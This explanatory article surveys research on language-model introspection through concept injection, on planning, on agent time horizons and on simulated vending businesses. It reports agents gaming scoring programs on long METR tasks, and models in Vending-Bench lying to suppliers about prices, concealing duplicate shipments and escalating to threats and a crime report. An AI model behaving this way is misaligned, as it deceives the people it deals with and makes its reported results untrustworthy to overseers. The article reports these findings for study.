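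The result depends heavily on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested it had noticed the injected concept.

### Thoughts, text and words the model did not choose

An injected concept might make a model misread its input. To test this, Lindsey gave models a sentence and injected an unrelated concept while they processed it. He then asked them either to name the word they were thinking about or to copy the sentence exactly. All the models performed well above chance at getting both answers right, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, so they had evidently not confused the injected concept with the text. But this experiment did not require the models to detect the injection, which may simply have caused them to output the concept's name.

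Another experiment is more revealing because Lindsey did not mention injection to the model. He showed it a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and then wrote the model's answer himself, using a random word such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say that word, it usually called it an accident. He then repeated the conversation, but injected the pattern for bread while the model was processing the original sentence. Opus 4.1 now accepted the word as its own more often, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it.

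The text was identical in both versions, so the model cannot have decided by rereading it alone. The model seems to have compared the word with activations from before the answer, which normally contain something like a prediction of what it is about to say. Injecting the pattern after the forced answer did not have the same effect. In this experiment, injections worked best at a layer just past the middle of the network and were ineffective at the later layer that had been best for detection. Lindsey suggests that models may have several narrow mechanisms like this and no general ability to inspect their own states.

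Lindsey also tested whether models can control their internal states, by telling them to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence. The internal pattern for aquariums was stronger than when he told them not to, though it was usually still present then. He acknowledges that this may not involve introspection, because a model could use the same machinery that prepares it to talk about a subject.

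Lindsey used only one or a few prompt wordings for each experiment. Models never encounter injections in training or ordinary use, and the pattern for bread may also represent other things in the model. Even in a successful trial, he could check only that the model had detected something and named it correctly. Opus 4.1 often added that the thought felt intrusive or unnaturally vivid, but it may have made up these details. Lindsey told VentureBeat that his results don't mean people should believe everything a model says about itself.

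### The circuit behind detection

Only Anthropic has access to Claude's activations, so outside researchers cannot inject anything into it. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied open models instead, mainly Google's Gemma 3 27B. Lindsey was one of the researchers, so this is not a fully independent check. They tested 500 concepts, and at their standard setting Gemma reported an injection on about 39% of trials with an injection and never on trials without one. False alarms stayed at zero when they told the model to be sceptical or gave it another reason to mention the concept. False alarms rose when the prompt hinted at what an injection might feel like, or asked the model to write a story about an AI reporting its internal state.

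The researchers then traced how Gemma arrived at a "yes", and found two stages:

1. Soon after the layer where the injection happens, a very large number of features (recurring patterns of activity in the network) respond to it. Different concepts set off different ones. Macar and colleagues call them evidence carriers.
2. In later layers, a smaller set of features, the gates, push the model towards answering "no". The evidence carriers suppress the gates, and the model can then say "yes".

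To test this account, the experimenters reset the main gates to their normal values during injected trials, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injected trials into normal ones, Gemma falsely reported injections up to 25% of the time. Resetting the gates had less effect on naming. When the experimenters supplied the "yes", Gemma named the concept 46% of the time, down from 58% before the reset. Detecting and naming a concept therefore seem to be largely separate processes.

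Macar and colleagues also tested a simpler explanation, that some concept patterns point in a "yes" direction. If so, subtracting the justice pattern from the bread pattern, for example, might trigger a "yes", but justice minus bread would point the opposite way and could not trigger one. Among pairs of easily detected concepts, both differences triggered detection 23% of the time, which a single "yes" direction cannot explain.

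The ability appears only after preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers and adjusts it to favour the better one. Before any training to act as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect a thought on about 40% of trials with an injected thought and 42% of trials without one, so its answers did not distinguish between them. OLMo, another open model, has published versions from each stage of its development. After it had learned to imitate good answers, its false alarms outnumbered its hits, and this reversed only after preference training. Preference training on any single subject area produced the effect to some degree, so models apparently do not learn detection from lessons about introspection. Macar and colleagues did not find out how they do learn it.

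Preference training also teaches models to refuse some requests, and perhaps to deny having thoughts. In a version of Gemma without the trained tendency to refuse, detection at a weaker injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. This could mean that the model became better at detecting injections, or only that it became more willing to report them. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, uses a measure from the psychology of perception that separates the two:

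d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. If a model only becomes more willing to say yes, its hits and false alarms both rise but its d′ stays the same. After the change, Gemma's d′ is 0.35 − (−1.45), or about 1.8. Its earlier d′ is uncertain because z has no finite value at 0%, but if the true false-alarm rate was 1 in 1,000, d′ was already about 1.85. Most of the increase in hits could therefore come from a greater willingness to report. That would fit Macar and colleagues' view that the model has an ability it does not normally show.

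They also trained a single list of numbers which, when added to Gemma's activations, raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used in the training, with no false alarms. If it had only made Gemma more willing to say yes, there would probably have been some false alarms, so Gemma seems to have become better at telling the trials apart. But the list was trained for exactly this task and may not help Gemma report anything else.

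### When the information does not reach the answer

*Latent Introspection* found that a model could detect a change to its internal state even though an ordinary conversation would not reveal this ability. The researchers injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, during the first exchange of a conversation. They stopped the injection before asking the model whether it had noticed one, so it had to rely on traces in its stored activations. The injection raised the probability of a "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When they added a document that explained how such traces might persist and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the probability was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one.

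They also estimated what the model would have answered if its computation had stopped at an earlier layer. After an injection, the estimated probability of "yes" came close to 100% a few layers before the end, then dropped sharply in the last two or three. The model seemed to have the relevant information but suppress it before answering.

Other results make the document's effect harder to interpret. When asked a vaguer question about whether some concept seemed especially salient, Qwen was 84% accurate with a document that contained only meaningless text. In a larger Llama model, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing. Injections also changed Qwen's answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by as much as 26 percentage points, but barely affected its answers to easy questions. Some of the apparent detection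 may therefore be general uncertainty.

Ferrara's own results, from August 2026, were negative. He altered the internal computation of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Across 78,000 measurements, the models did no better than chance. Simple classifiers trained on the activations of two of the models could tell altered runs from normal ones with 75% and 96% accuracy, so those activations did contain information about the change. A model fine-tuned to report such changes got all 200 of its test trials right. One model without this fine-tuning always gave the same answer, but stated less confidence in it after a real change.

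*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found much the same in November for injected states of pain. The injected state changed how a model behaved, and a model could be trained to name it without error. Without that training, models reported pain no more often than in matched comparison trials, except in one test where they reported it 2.2 percentage points more often.

Ferrara's result is hard to reconcile with *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, published a month later, in which models of similar size often detected an injection and located it. One likely reason is that the later study used the best layer and strength for each model and the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, while Ferrara tested a much wider range of changes. The results could both be correct if small models can report only a few kinds of change.

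Anthropic's more recent work may help explain why some states are easier to report than others. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, by Dehaene and Naccache, describes a July 2026 study that identified a set of reportable representations, called "J-space", in the middle layers of a language model. A state outside J-space might influence behaviour without the model being able to report it. But the study concerns which contents a model can put into words, and does not show whether newer Claude models detect injections more often than Opus 4.1 did. The detection studies from the second half of 2026 cannot show this either, because they used open models, most of them far smaller than the leading systems.

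### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

When a small model says "yes" to being asked whether it detects an injection, the answer may have nothing to do with detection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injections also made small models more likely to answer "yes" to questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Lindsey found no such effect in Opus 4.1, and *IFT* acknowledges that larger models may not have the problem.

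Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two of the largest open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with stricter controls. For example, they asked whether a researcher had injected a thought into a different model. At many layers, an injection made the models answer yes to this question as often as to the one about themselves. At one of the better layers, a strong injection made Qwen say 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims. Lederman and Mahowald therefore conclude that detection is real at some layers, but the raw rates clearly include some bias towards agreeing with what the experimenter suggests.

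Their main finding is that the models often detect that something has changed but can't identify what. They injected 821 concepts. Qwen reported an injection on up to 54% of coherent trials, depending on the layer, but named the concept correctly on at most 14%. Of the wrong concepts it named, 75% were "apple". If Qwen had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong answers should have been related to it, such as "milk" for "bread". Instead, it defaulted to common, concrete and pleasant things.

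The timing of Qwen's guesses supports the same conclusion. Its wrong guesses came about 12 words into its reply, while correct ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. In another experiment, the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer. It detected injections about as often as before, but at middle and later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Most likely, Qwen first detects that something is odd and then guesses, and a continuing injection sometimes makes the right word appear in its reply.

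The results from the smaller Qwen model partly conflict with this. *Latent Introspection* reports that the model, when given a list of nine concepts, could identify several of them long after the injection had stopped, although it never identified cats or bread. Lederman and Mahowald reply that traces of a concept can make the model more likely to name it without recognising the traces as part of its own state.

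Lederman and Mahowald's result weakens the claim that models can read their own thoughts, but not the claim that models can detect a change to their internal state. People, too, can tell that they feel unwell without being able to say what is wrong. Lederman and Mahowald still call what they found introspection.

### Injected thoughts and strange prompts

Singh and colleagues question what the models are detecting. In Lindsey's trials, a model's state was unusual exactly when someone had altered its activations, so a correct answer cannot show whether the model detected the alteration or only that its state was unusual. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which nobody altered the activations, but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept.

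Two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, reproduced Lindsey's result with few false alarms on normal trials, but they also reported injections when only the prompt was strange. The researchers then added a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed close to chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen3 mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also reproduced Lindsey's result but failed the three-way test. A fourth model, Qwen2.5 72B, almost never reported an injection.

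The mistakes on the original two-answer question do not count much against the models, because an instruction to be obsessed with sushi does change a model's activations, and neither "injected thought" nor "nothing" describes that change well. The failure with three answers is more serious, because the prompt contained evidence the models could have used. It suggests that their reports respond to anything unusual, whatever its source.

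Confusing the two sources does not rule out introspection because, as Singh and colleagues point out, a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from. Telling the sources apart would not have proved introspection either, since they hold that introspection requires a second-order representation of the state.

They use an imaginary mechanism to explain why accuracy cannot establish this. Suppose that injections make activations unusually large, and that a simple rule makes the model write "my activations were altered" whenever their size passes a threshold. The report would be accurate and would depend on the state it describes, not on anything in the text. But nothing in the mechanism would represent the activations as the model's own state. Real self-monitoring could produce the same answers, so we cannot distinguish the two by their scores on the task.

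Singh and colleagues compare the stronger ability to a feature of some programming languages called reflection. Every program uses the values in its memory, but a reflective program can also obtain a description of those values and act on it. They suggest three kinds of evidence that a model does something similar:

- The supposed representation responds to many kinds of abnormal processing, if that is what it represents.
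- Other parts of the model use it as information about the model, for example to express less confidence or correct a mistake.
- It follows the thing it is supposed to represent even when the usual cue is missing or misleading.

### What the circuit evidence adds

The internal evidence rules out the simplest version of the threshold mechanism. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* tested three open models by showing them ten marked words and injecting a concept at one word or at none. The models gave the right position 54%, 44% and 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Injecting random patterns of the same size brought performance below chance, so the models were not just responding to large activations. The models also did poorly when the concept appeared in the text instead of being injected. That counts somewhat against the idea that they treat injections and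 odd text alike, though one odd word in a list is a much milder disturbance than an instruction to be obsessed with something.

The models were less reliable on normal trials, when their internal state had not been changed. They correctly answered "none" on 89%, 63% and 88% of these trials, and in one version of the task Llama 3.1 8B did so on only 13%.

The researchers traced the answers to attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another. One group of heads mainly affected whether the model reported a change, and another mainly affected which position it gave. When the researchers gave the first group signals from an injection at one position and the second group signals from an injection at another, the models named the second group's position about 38% to 40% of the time and the first group's 3% to 5%. Macar and colleagues found that no single attention head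 was critical in their larger Gemma model, so the components may differ between models or tasks. Both studies still found an early signal that something had changed and a later stage that controlled the report.

This is good evidence that the reports depend on the models' internal states in a fairly complex way, but it does not meet Singh and colleagues' stronger requirement. Evidence carriers show some generality because they respond to many different concepts, but these experiments disturbed the models only by injection. Nobody has shown that a model uses the same circuit when its processing goes wrong for ordinary reasons, or that it relies on the signal to check its own work. The gates are another reason for caution, because many of them are active around negative answers to questions of all kinds and may be part of a general tendency to say "no" that an injection disrupts.

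*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* argues that detecting anomalies and introspecting are not mutually exclusive. It counts a report of an internal change as introspective if the report depends on that change through an internal route and does not just translate the change into words. Under that definition, some open models can introspect a little. Under Singh and colleagues' definition, the question is unresolved, and answering it will require experiments on the circuits, such as triggering the cue without the condition it normally signals.

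### People also invent explanations

A model that invents the content of an injected thought may still have some self-knowledge, since people do something similar. In an influential 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often give plausible but false accounts of why they acted. Lederman and Mahowald see the same pattern in the models they tested, which detect that something is unusual and then make up what it was. Ferrara cites research in which people failed to notice that an experimenter had swapped the option they had chosen for another. Opus 4.1 made a comparable mistake when it accepted "bread" as its own word and gave a reason for it.

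Singh and colleagues draw a more cautious lesson from the same history. Psychologists have repeatedly found that apparent self-knowledge came from a shallow cue. For example, people judge how well they have memorised something partly by how familiar it feels, rather than by inspecting the memory itself. Researchers can be misled in the same way about models, which have learned from a great deal of human writing about inner life.

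No comparable figures exist for people. Ferrara notes that an experimenter cannot set a particular representation in a person's brain and then ask the person about it, so nobody knows whether people would notice more than 20% of injected thoughts or how often they would say "apple".

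## How far ahead language models plan

Language models write one token at a time, but this does not rule out planning. Some people argue that it does, because a model picks each word before the later ones exist and cannot go back and change it. But the computation that picks a word could still take into account what might come later. People also speak one word at a time, and they often know how a sentence will end when they start it.

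The mathematics of next-token prediction does not rule out planning. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens can describe any writing process, including that of a novelist who works out the ending first. Whether a model looks ahead depends on what it computes before each word, which researchers at Anthropic examined directly in 2025.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have improvised until the last word and then looked for one that rhymed and made sense, or it might have chosen the rhyme first and written a line that led to it. Anthropic says the researchers had expected it to improvise.

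Researchers separated the model's activations into features and traced which ones contributed to the word "rabbit" at the end of the second line. Some of the most important were active at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. The first line ended in "grab it", and features for its final sound had activated features for words that could end the second line, including "rabbit" and "habit".

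An active feature may have no effect on the output, so the researchers also changed the features. According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, the line ended with "jaguar" when they suppressed the rhyme, and with "habit" when they suppressed only "rabbit". The "rabbit" features had also helped to produce the words "like a" in the middle of the line, and without them the model wrote a phrase that suited "habit" instead.

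Adding the feature for a new word could change the whole line. In a poem that began with moonlight, the model's own second line ended with "night". When the researchers added the feature for "green" at the line break, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". When they added "rabbit", it wrote about the path of "a lone white rabbit". Across 25 poems, the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, changing these features had an effect only at the line break.

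This is strong evidence that the model chose its rhyme in advance and wrote towards it, at least some of the time. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed planned words in the rest, or the model may sometimes improvise.

The planning horizon is also very short. The second line of the carrot poem has seven words, so the model chose the seventh before writing the first. Nothing happened while it wrote the line that might have required a different rhyme. The experiment therefore shows the model making a present choice for the sake of a later one, but it doesn't show the model revising a plan, which long-range planning also requires.

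### Stacking blocks

A model can plan much further ahead by writing its plan down before acting. Researchers usually test this explicit planning with puzzles that have exact rules, the best known of which involves stacking blocks.

In the puzzle, a hand can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose block C is on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Putting B on C first buries A under both. Moving C to the table and then putting A on B is also a mistake, because A has to come off again before B can move onto C. The solution is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. Each wrong start achieves part of the goal, so a system that completes whichever part it can first will have to undo some of its work.

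Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his group built such puzzles into a set of tests, *PlanBench* (2022). GPT-4 failed most of the block-stacking tests. The group also disguised the puzzles by renaming everything. Picking up a block became "attack", for example, and a free hand became "harmony". The rules stayed the same, so any solution to the ordinary puzzle also solved the disguised one.

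Language models solved at most a few percent of the disguised puzzles until September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. This was an early reasoning model, trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 ordinary puzzles, which had three to five blocks and needed between 2 and 16 steps. It solved 52.8% of the disguised puzzles, and 37.3% when the new names were random, where earlier models had scored zero. But it did much worse on harder ordinary puzzles.

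Current models are far stronger than o1-preview, so these scores are out of date, but the dispute about how to interpret such scores is still relevant. One side holds that models mostly recall and adapt solutions. Renaming the moves would not affect a program that searched through possible moves, whereas o1-preview lost almost half its score when the names changed. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) adds that the length of o1-preview's reasoning did not track the number of positions a search would have had to examine.

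However, a model cannot have memorised solutions to puzzles with random names, so solving more than a third of them required more than recalling text. The random names may also make the puzzles harder for reasons that have little to do with planning. People would probably find them confusing too, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's safety filter blocked one response to such a puzzle as possibly dangerous content.

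Neither side's evidence is decisive, partly because ordinary block-stacking does not require search. Anyone can solve it by putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up. A model that had learned this recipe would score well without looking ahead, and the length of its reasoning would depend on the number of blocks. Search and recall can also work together, as they did in AlphaGo, whose tree search tested moves suggested by a network that imitated human players. A better test would use puzzles that have no such recipe, or look inside the model as the rhyme experiment did.

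### METR's time horizon

A five-block puzzle is a much smaller task than a week's work. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures agents on a wider range of tasks, mainly in software. It reports a time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a human expert would need, and the agent may be much faster or slower.

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long an expert takes on each task. It then fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, to predict the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. One way to write the curve is

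probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

Fitting the curve means finding the values of h and b that make the agent's results most likely. Suppose that b is 1 and that an agent succeeds on a one-hour task and fails on a four-hour task. If h were 8 hours, the agent would have an 8/9 chance of succeeding on the first task and a 1/3 chance of failing on the second, so the chance of both results would be about 30%. If h were 2 hours, each chance would be 2/3, and the chance of both results would be about 44%. No other value of h makes these results more likely, so the estimated horizon is 2 hours. METR fits both h and b, using many more tasks.

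The newest figures come from METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which covers the best public models of February and March. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives them as a horizon of about 12 hours for a 50% chance of success and about 1.5 hours for an 80% chance. A curve through both points has a b of 2/3, and makes these predictions:

| Time an expert needs | Predicted chance of success |
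|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 80% |
| 3 hours | 72% |
| 6 hours | 61% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 39% |
| 96 hours | 20% |

METR thought the companies' unreleased models probably had time horizons of at least 16 hours at a 50% chance of success, and 3 to 4 hours at 80%. All these figures predate Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6, so current horizons are probably longer.

The estimates are very uncertain. The range for the 12-hour figure is 5 to 61 hours, mostly because METR has few long tasks. In a January update, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, 31 of which take at least eight hours. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated how long the others take. It also found that the trend over time depends somewhat on which tasks are included.

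METR's reviewers also judged that, on tasks longer than eight hours, at least 16% of the runs scored as successes were illegitimate. An agent can sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the job properly, and it has more opportunities to do so on a long task.

A single time horizon also hides large differences between kinds of work, which seem to matter at least as much as task length. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, well below the rate expected from the table. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in another area.

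A more basic problem is that METR's time-horizon measure does not separate tasks that require planning from tasks that require only persistence, such as translating a thousand-page manual. An agent with a 12-hour horizon therefore does not necessarily think 12 hours ahead.

### Long jobs and frequent feedback

Agents have improved quickly at paid work. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on 240 real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Many of the failures were basic, and about 36% involved incomplete or malformed work. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

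That is a large change in 13 months, and these are jobs that people were paid to do. But a freelance project usually comes with a written brief from a client who has already decided what they want. An agent can also easily change its early choices until it hands in the work, which a business often can't do.

Software projects can be much longer. Bun, a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs, had about 535,000 lines of code in a language called Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving that code to Rust in 11 days, with Claude writing the code and Sumner as the only engineer supervising. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used an early version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

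Sumner decided that the project was worth doing because he was tired of worrying about crashes, which he blamed partly on Bun's mix of automatic and manual memory management. He also designed the process. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, calls it extremely sophisticated and mentions trial runs and adversarial review, in which a reviewer looks for faults in the work. So a person did much of the highest-level planning, while the agents did an enormous amount of work at lower levels.

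The goal was also unusually clear. When engineers translate a program into another language, the old version shows what the new one should do, and they can compare the two piece by piece. An agent can write a piece, run it, see what breaks and fix it within minutes. It can work like this for days without having to foresee problems more than a few steps ahead.

Feedback from tests can make an agent much more likely to finish a long job, even if the agent gets no better at planning. Suppose a job has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If a single unnoticed mistake ruins the job, the agent's chance of finishing is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Now suppose that a test catches every mistake and the agent gets one more try at the step. If the second try is also right 99% of the time, a step goes wrong only once in 10,000, and the chance of finishing rises to 99%. Real tests miss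 some mistakes, and an agent may make the same mistake twice, but even imperfect tests can make an unreliable agent fairly reliable.

Anthropic describes a newer project that involved more design. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that an engineer asked Fable 5.2 to create a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 other agents for eight days, and the system they produced can start up on a laptop, store files and display windows. The model had no old version to copy and had to divide the work so that the parts would fit together. This makes the project better evidence of planning than the Bun port, although operating systems are well documented and the agents could test their code throughout.

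Long jobs can also fail for reasons unrelated to planning. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store, but it needed one avoidable intervention by a person because it had forgotten where it had stored some login details.

### Work that no program can check

Research is harder to check than software, and agents are noticeably worse at it. The research group Epoch AI has been giving models its own everyday work, such as analysing data, designing graphics and planning research, and grading them by the standard it expects of employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65% in October. They did better on clearly defined tasks than on those requiring judgement.

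One mistake is especially relevant to planning because it involved failing to revise an early decision. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Instead of going back to raise the limit, it treated these failures as a key finding about the models.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in November, and none met Epoch's standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with these habits will seldom notice that its plan needs revising. Two Claude models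 matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, so the weakness does not extend to all skilled work.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents longer to recover from a bad start. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers about AI and gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each one. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agent's results and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

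The agents completed all the engineering without help. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary of the study, reports that the experts found some of the proposed directions impressive. But the agents soon dropped those directions based on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. Both agents finished with hours left and more than half of the budget unspent.

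As instructed, the agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and pointed out many of the faults that the experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to what they had already written. The feedback was an opinion about the whole project, not a failed test that pointed to a particular line of code, and acting on it would have meant abandoning days of work for something less certain.

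Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that one model or one set of tools caused them. Stronger models have come out since, but nobody has published the same test on them.

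Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between verifiable tasks, where it is easy to check whether the agent has succeeded, and open-ended ones, where it is not. They cite the six-day study, which all three worked on, as evidence. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, so they are arguing that progress is uneven, not that it has a permanent limit.

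The contrast fits most of this evidence. Tasks that a program can score are easier to train on, and an agent can use the scores to correct itself as it works. But a clear score does not always help, because it can show that an idea is poor without showing what to try next. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The agents could run experiments to measure their progress, and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, yet their best methods achieved only 15% of the published method's improvement.

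## Language models running simulated businesses for a year

A simulated business is a good test of planning because decisions have delayed consequences and the agent's bank balance gives a clear score. Each decision, such as whether to order more cola, is easy, but stock, cash and prices affect one another for months.

### How a small mistake grows

Suppose a vending machine starts with 30 cans and its owner has $60. The machine sells six cans a day at $2 each. New cans cost $1 each, deliveries take five days, and the site fee is $4 a day. An owner who cannot pay the fee goes out of business.

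One owner orders 30 cans on the first day and again whenever a delivery arrives, so each delivery comes just as the machine runs out. Another orders 30 cans only when the machine is empty. This is how much cash each has at the end of the day:

| Day | Orders in time | Orders when empty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $70 | $100 |
| 10 | $80 | $50 |
| 15 | $90 | $90 |
| 20 | $100 | $40 |
| 40 | $140 | $20 |
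| 60 | $180 | $0 |

The owner who orders late is ahead on day 5 and level on day 15, but only because they have not yet paid for their next cans. Their machine is empty half the time, so every ten days they make $30 on cans and pay $40 in fees. They fail on day 68, with 30 cans on the way.

Ordering too much can be just as harmful. A third owner spends all $60 on 60 cans on the first day, and has $40 again by the time the cans arrive. If cold weather then cuts sales to one can a day, the owner loses $2 a day and fails on day 26, with about 40 cans unsold. The owner could still save the business by stocking something that sells in winter, but each day of waiting leaves less money to buy it.

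### The first Vending-Bench

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025), who run the AI evaluation company Andon Labs, gave agents a business much like this one. Each agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day for its vending machine. It could send emails, search the web and keep notes, and it directed a second agent that stocked the machine, set prices and collected cash. GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies and set each product's usual price, its usual sales and how strongly sales responded to price.

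A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and used about 25 million tokens, but the agent saw only the latest 30,000 at any time. Each model had five runs. For comparison, one person did the same job for five hours through a chat interface.

| Operator | Average final net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
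| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Net worth included unsold stock, valued at what the agent had paid for it. In its best run, Sonnet kept ordering new products when it could have restocked the machine from storage. Across all runs by the top two models, only one ended with more than $500 in cash. Sonnet's lead therefore came partly from unsold stock. The human comparison is also limited, because one person's result is a poor measure of what people can do.

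All the models had runs that collapsed, often because of the same small misunderstanding. The agent read an expected delivery date in a supplier's email and tried to stock the machine on the morning of that date, before the goods had arrived. A person who got the resulting error would probably have checked again later. In its shortest run, Sonnet decided that the business had failed and announced that it was closing. When the $2 fee continued, it tried to report a financial crime to the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and threatened legal action, at first giving 30 days' notice and eventually one second. In another run, o3-mini began typing its commands as ordinary text and could not use its tools for about 1,300 messages.

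Backlund and Petersson doubted that full context windows caused the agents' breakdowns, since the limit of 30,000 tokens was far below what the models could accept. Sonnet also kept selling for an average of 51 days after reaching the limit, when its input had stopped growing. Across nine models, the correlation between the day a model reached the limit and the day its sales stopped was only 0.17. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger limit.

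This is fairly good evidence that long inputs alone did not cause the collapses. It is weaker evidence against forgetting as the cause, because once the memory is full, each new message replaces an old one. The agents could save information in their notes, but Sonnet wrote long daily summaries and never reread them.

### Dishonest suppliers and invented quotes

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some suppliers now overcharge or change the terms of a deal, and even reliable ones can go out of business. Deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock doesn't count.

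Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models to the leaderboard in September. These were the leading scores and some others, averaged over five or six runs:

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
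| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 |

According to Epoch AI, the designers estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times the best score. They calculated this from earnings of $206 a day over 302 days rather than measuring a person's performance.

Andon Labs found that the best models used their tools at a steady rate all year and got good prices by bargaining or finding better suppliers. Some of the bargaining was dishonest. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying a supplier $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00. The first supplier had refused its request for a $1.00 price, but the second agreed to it. In another, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices.

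These false statements were probably not memory errors, because Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers and kept goods it had never been charged for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments.

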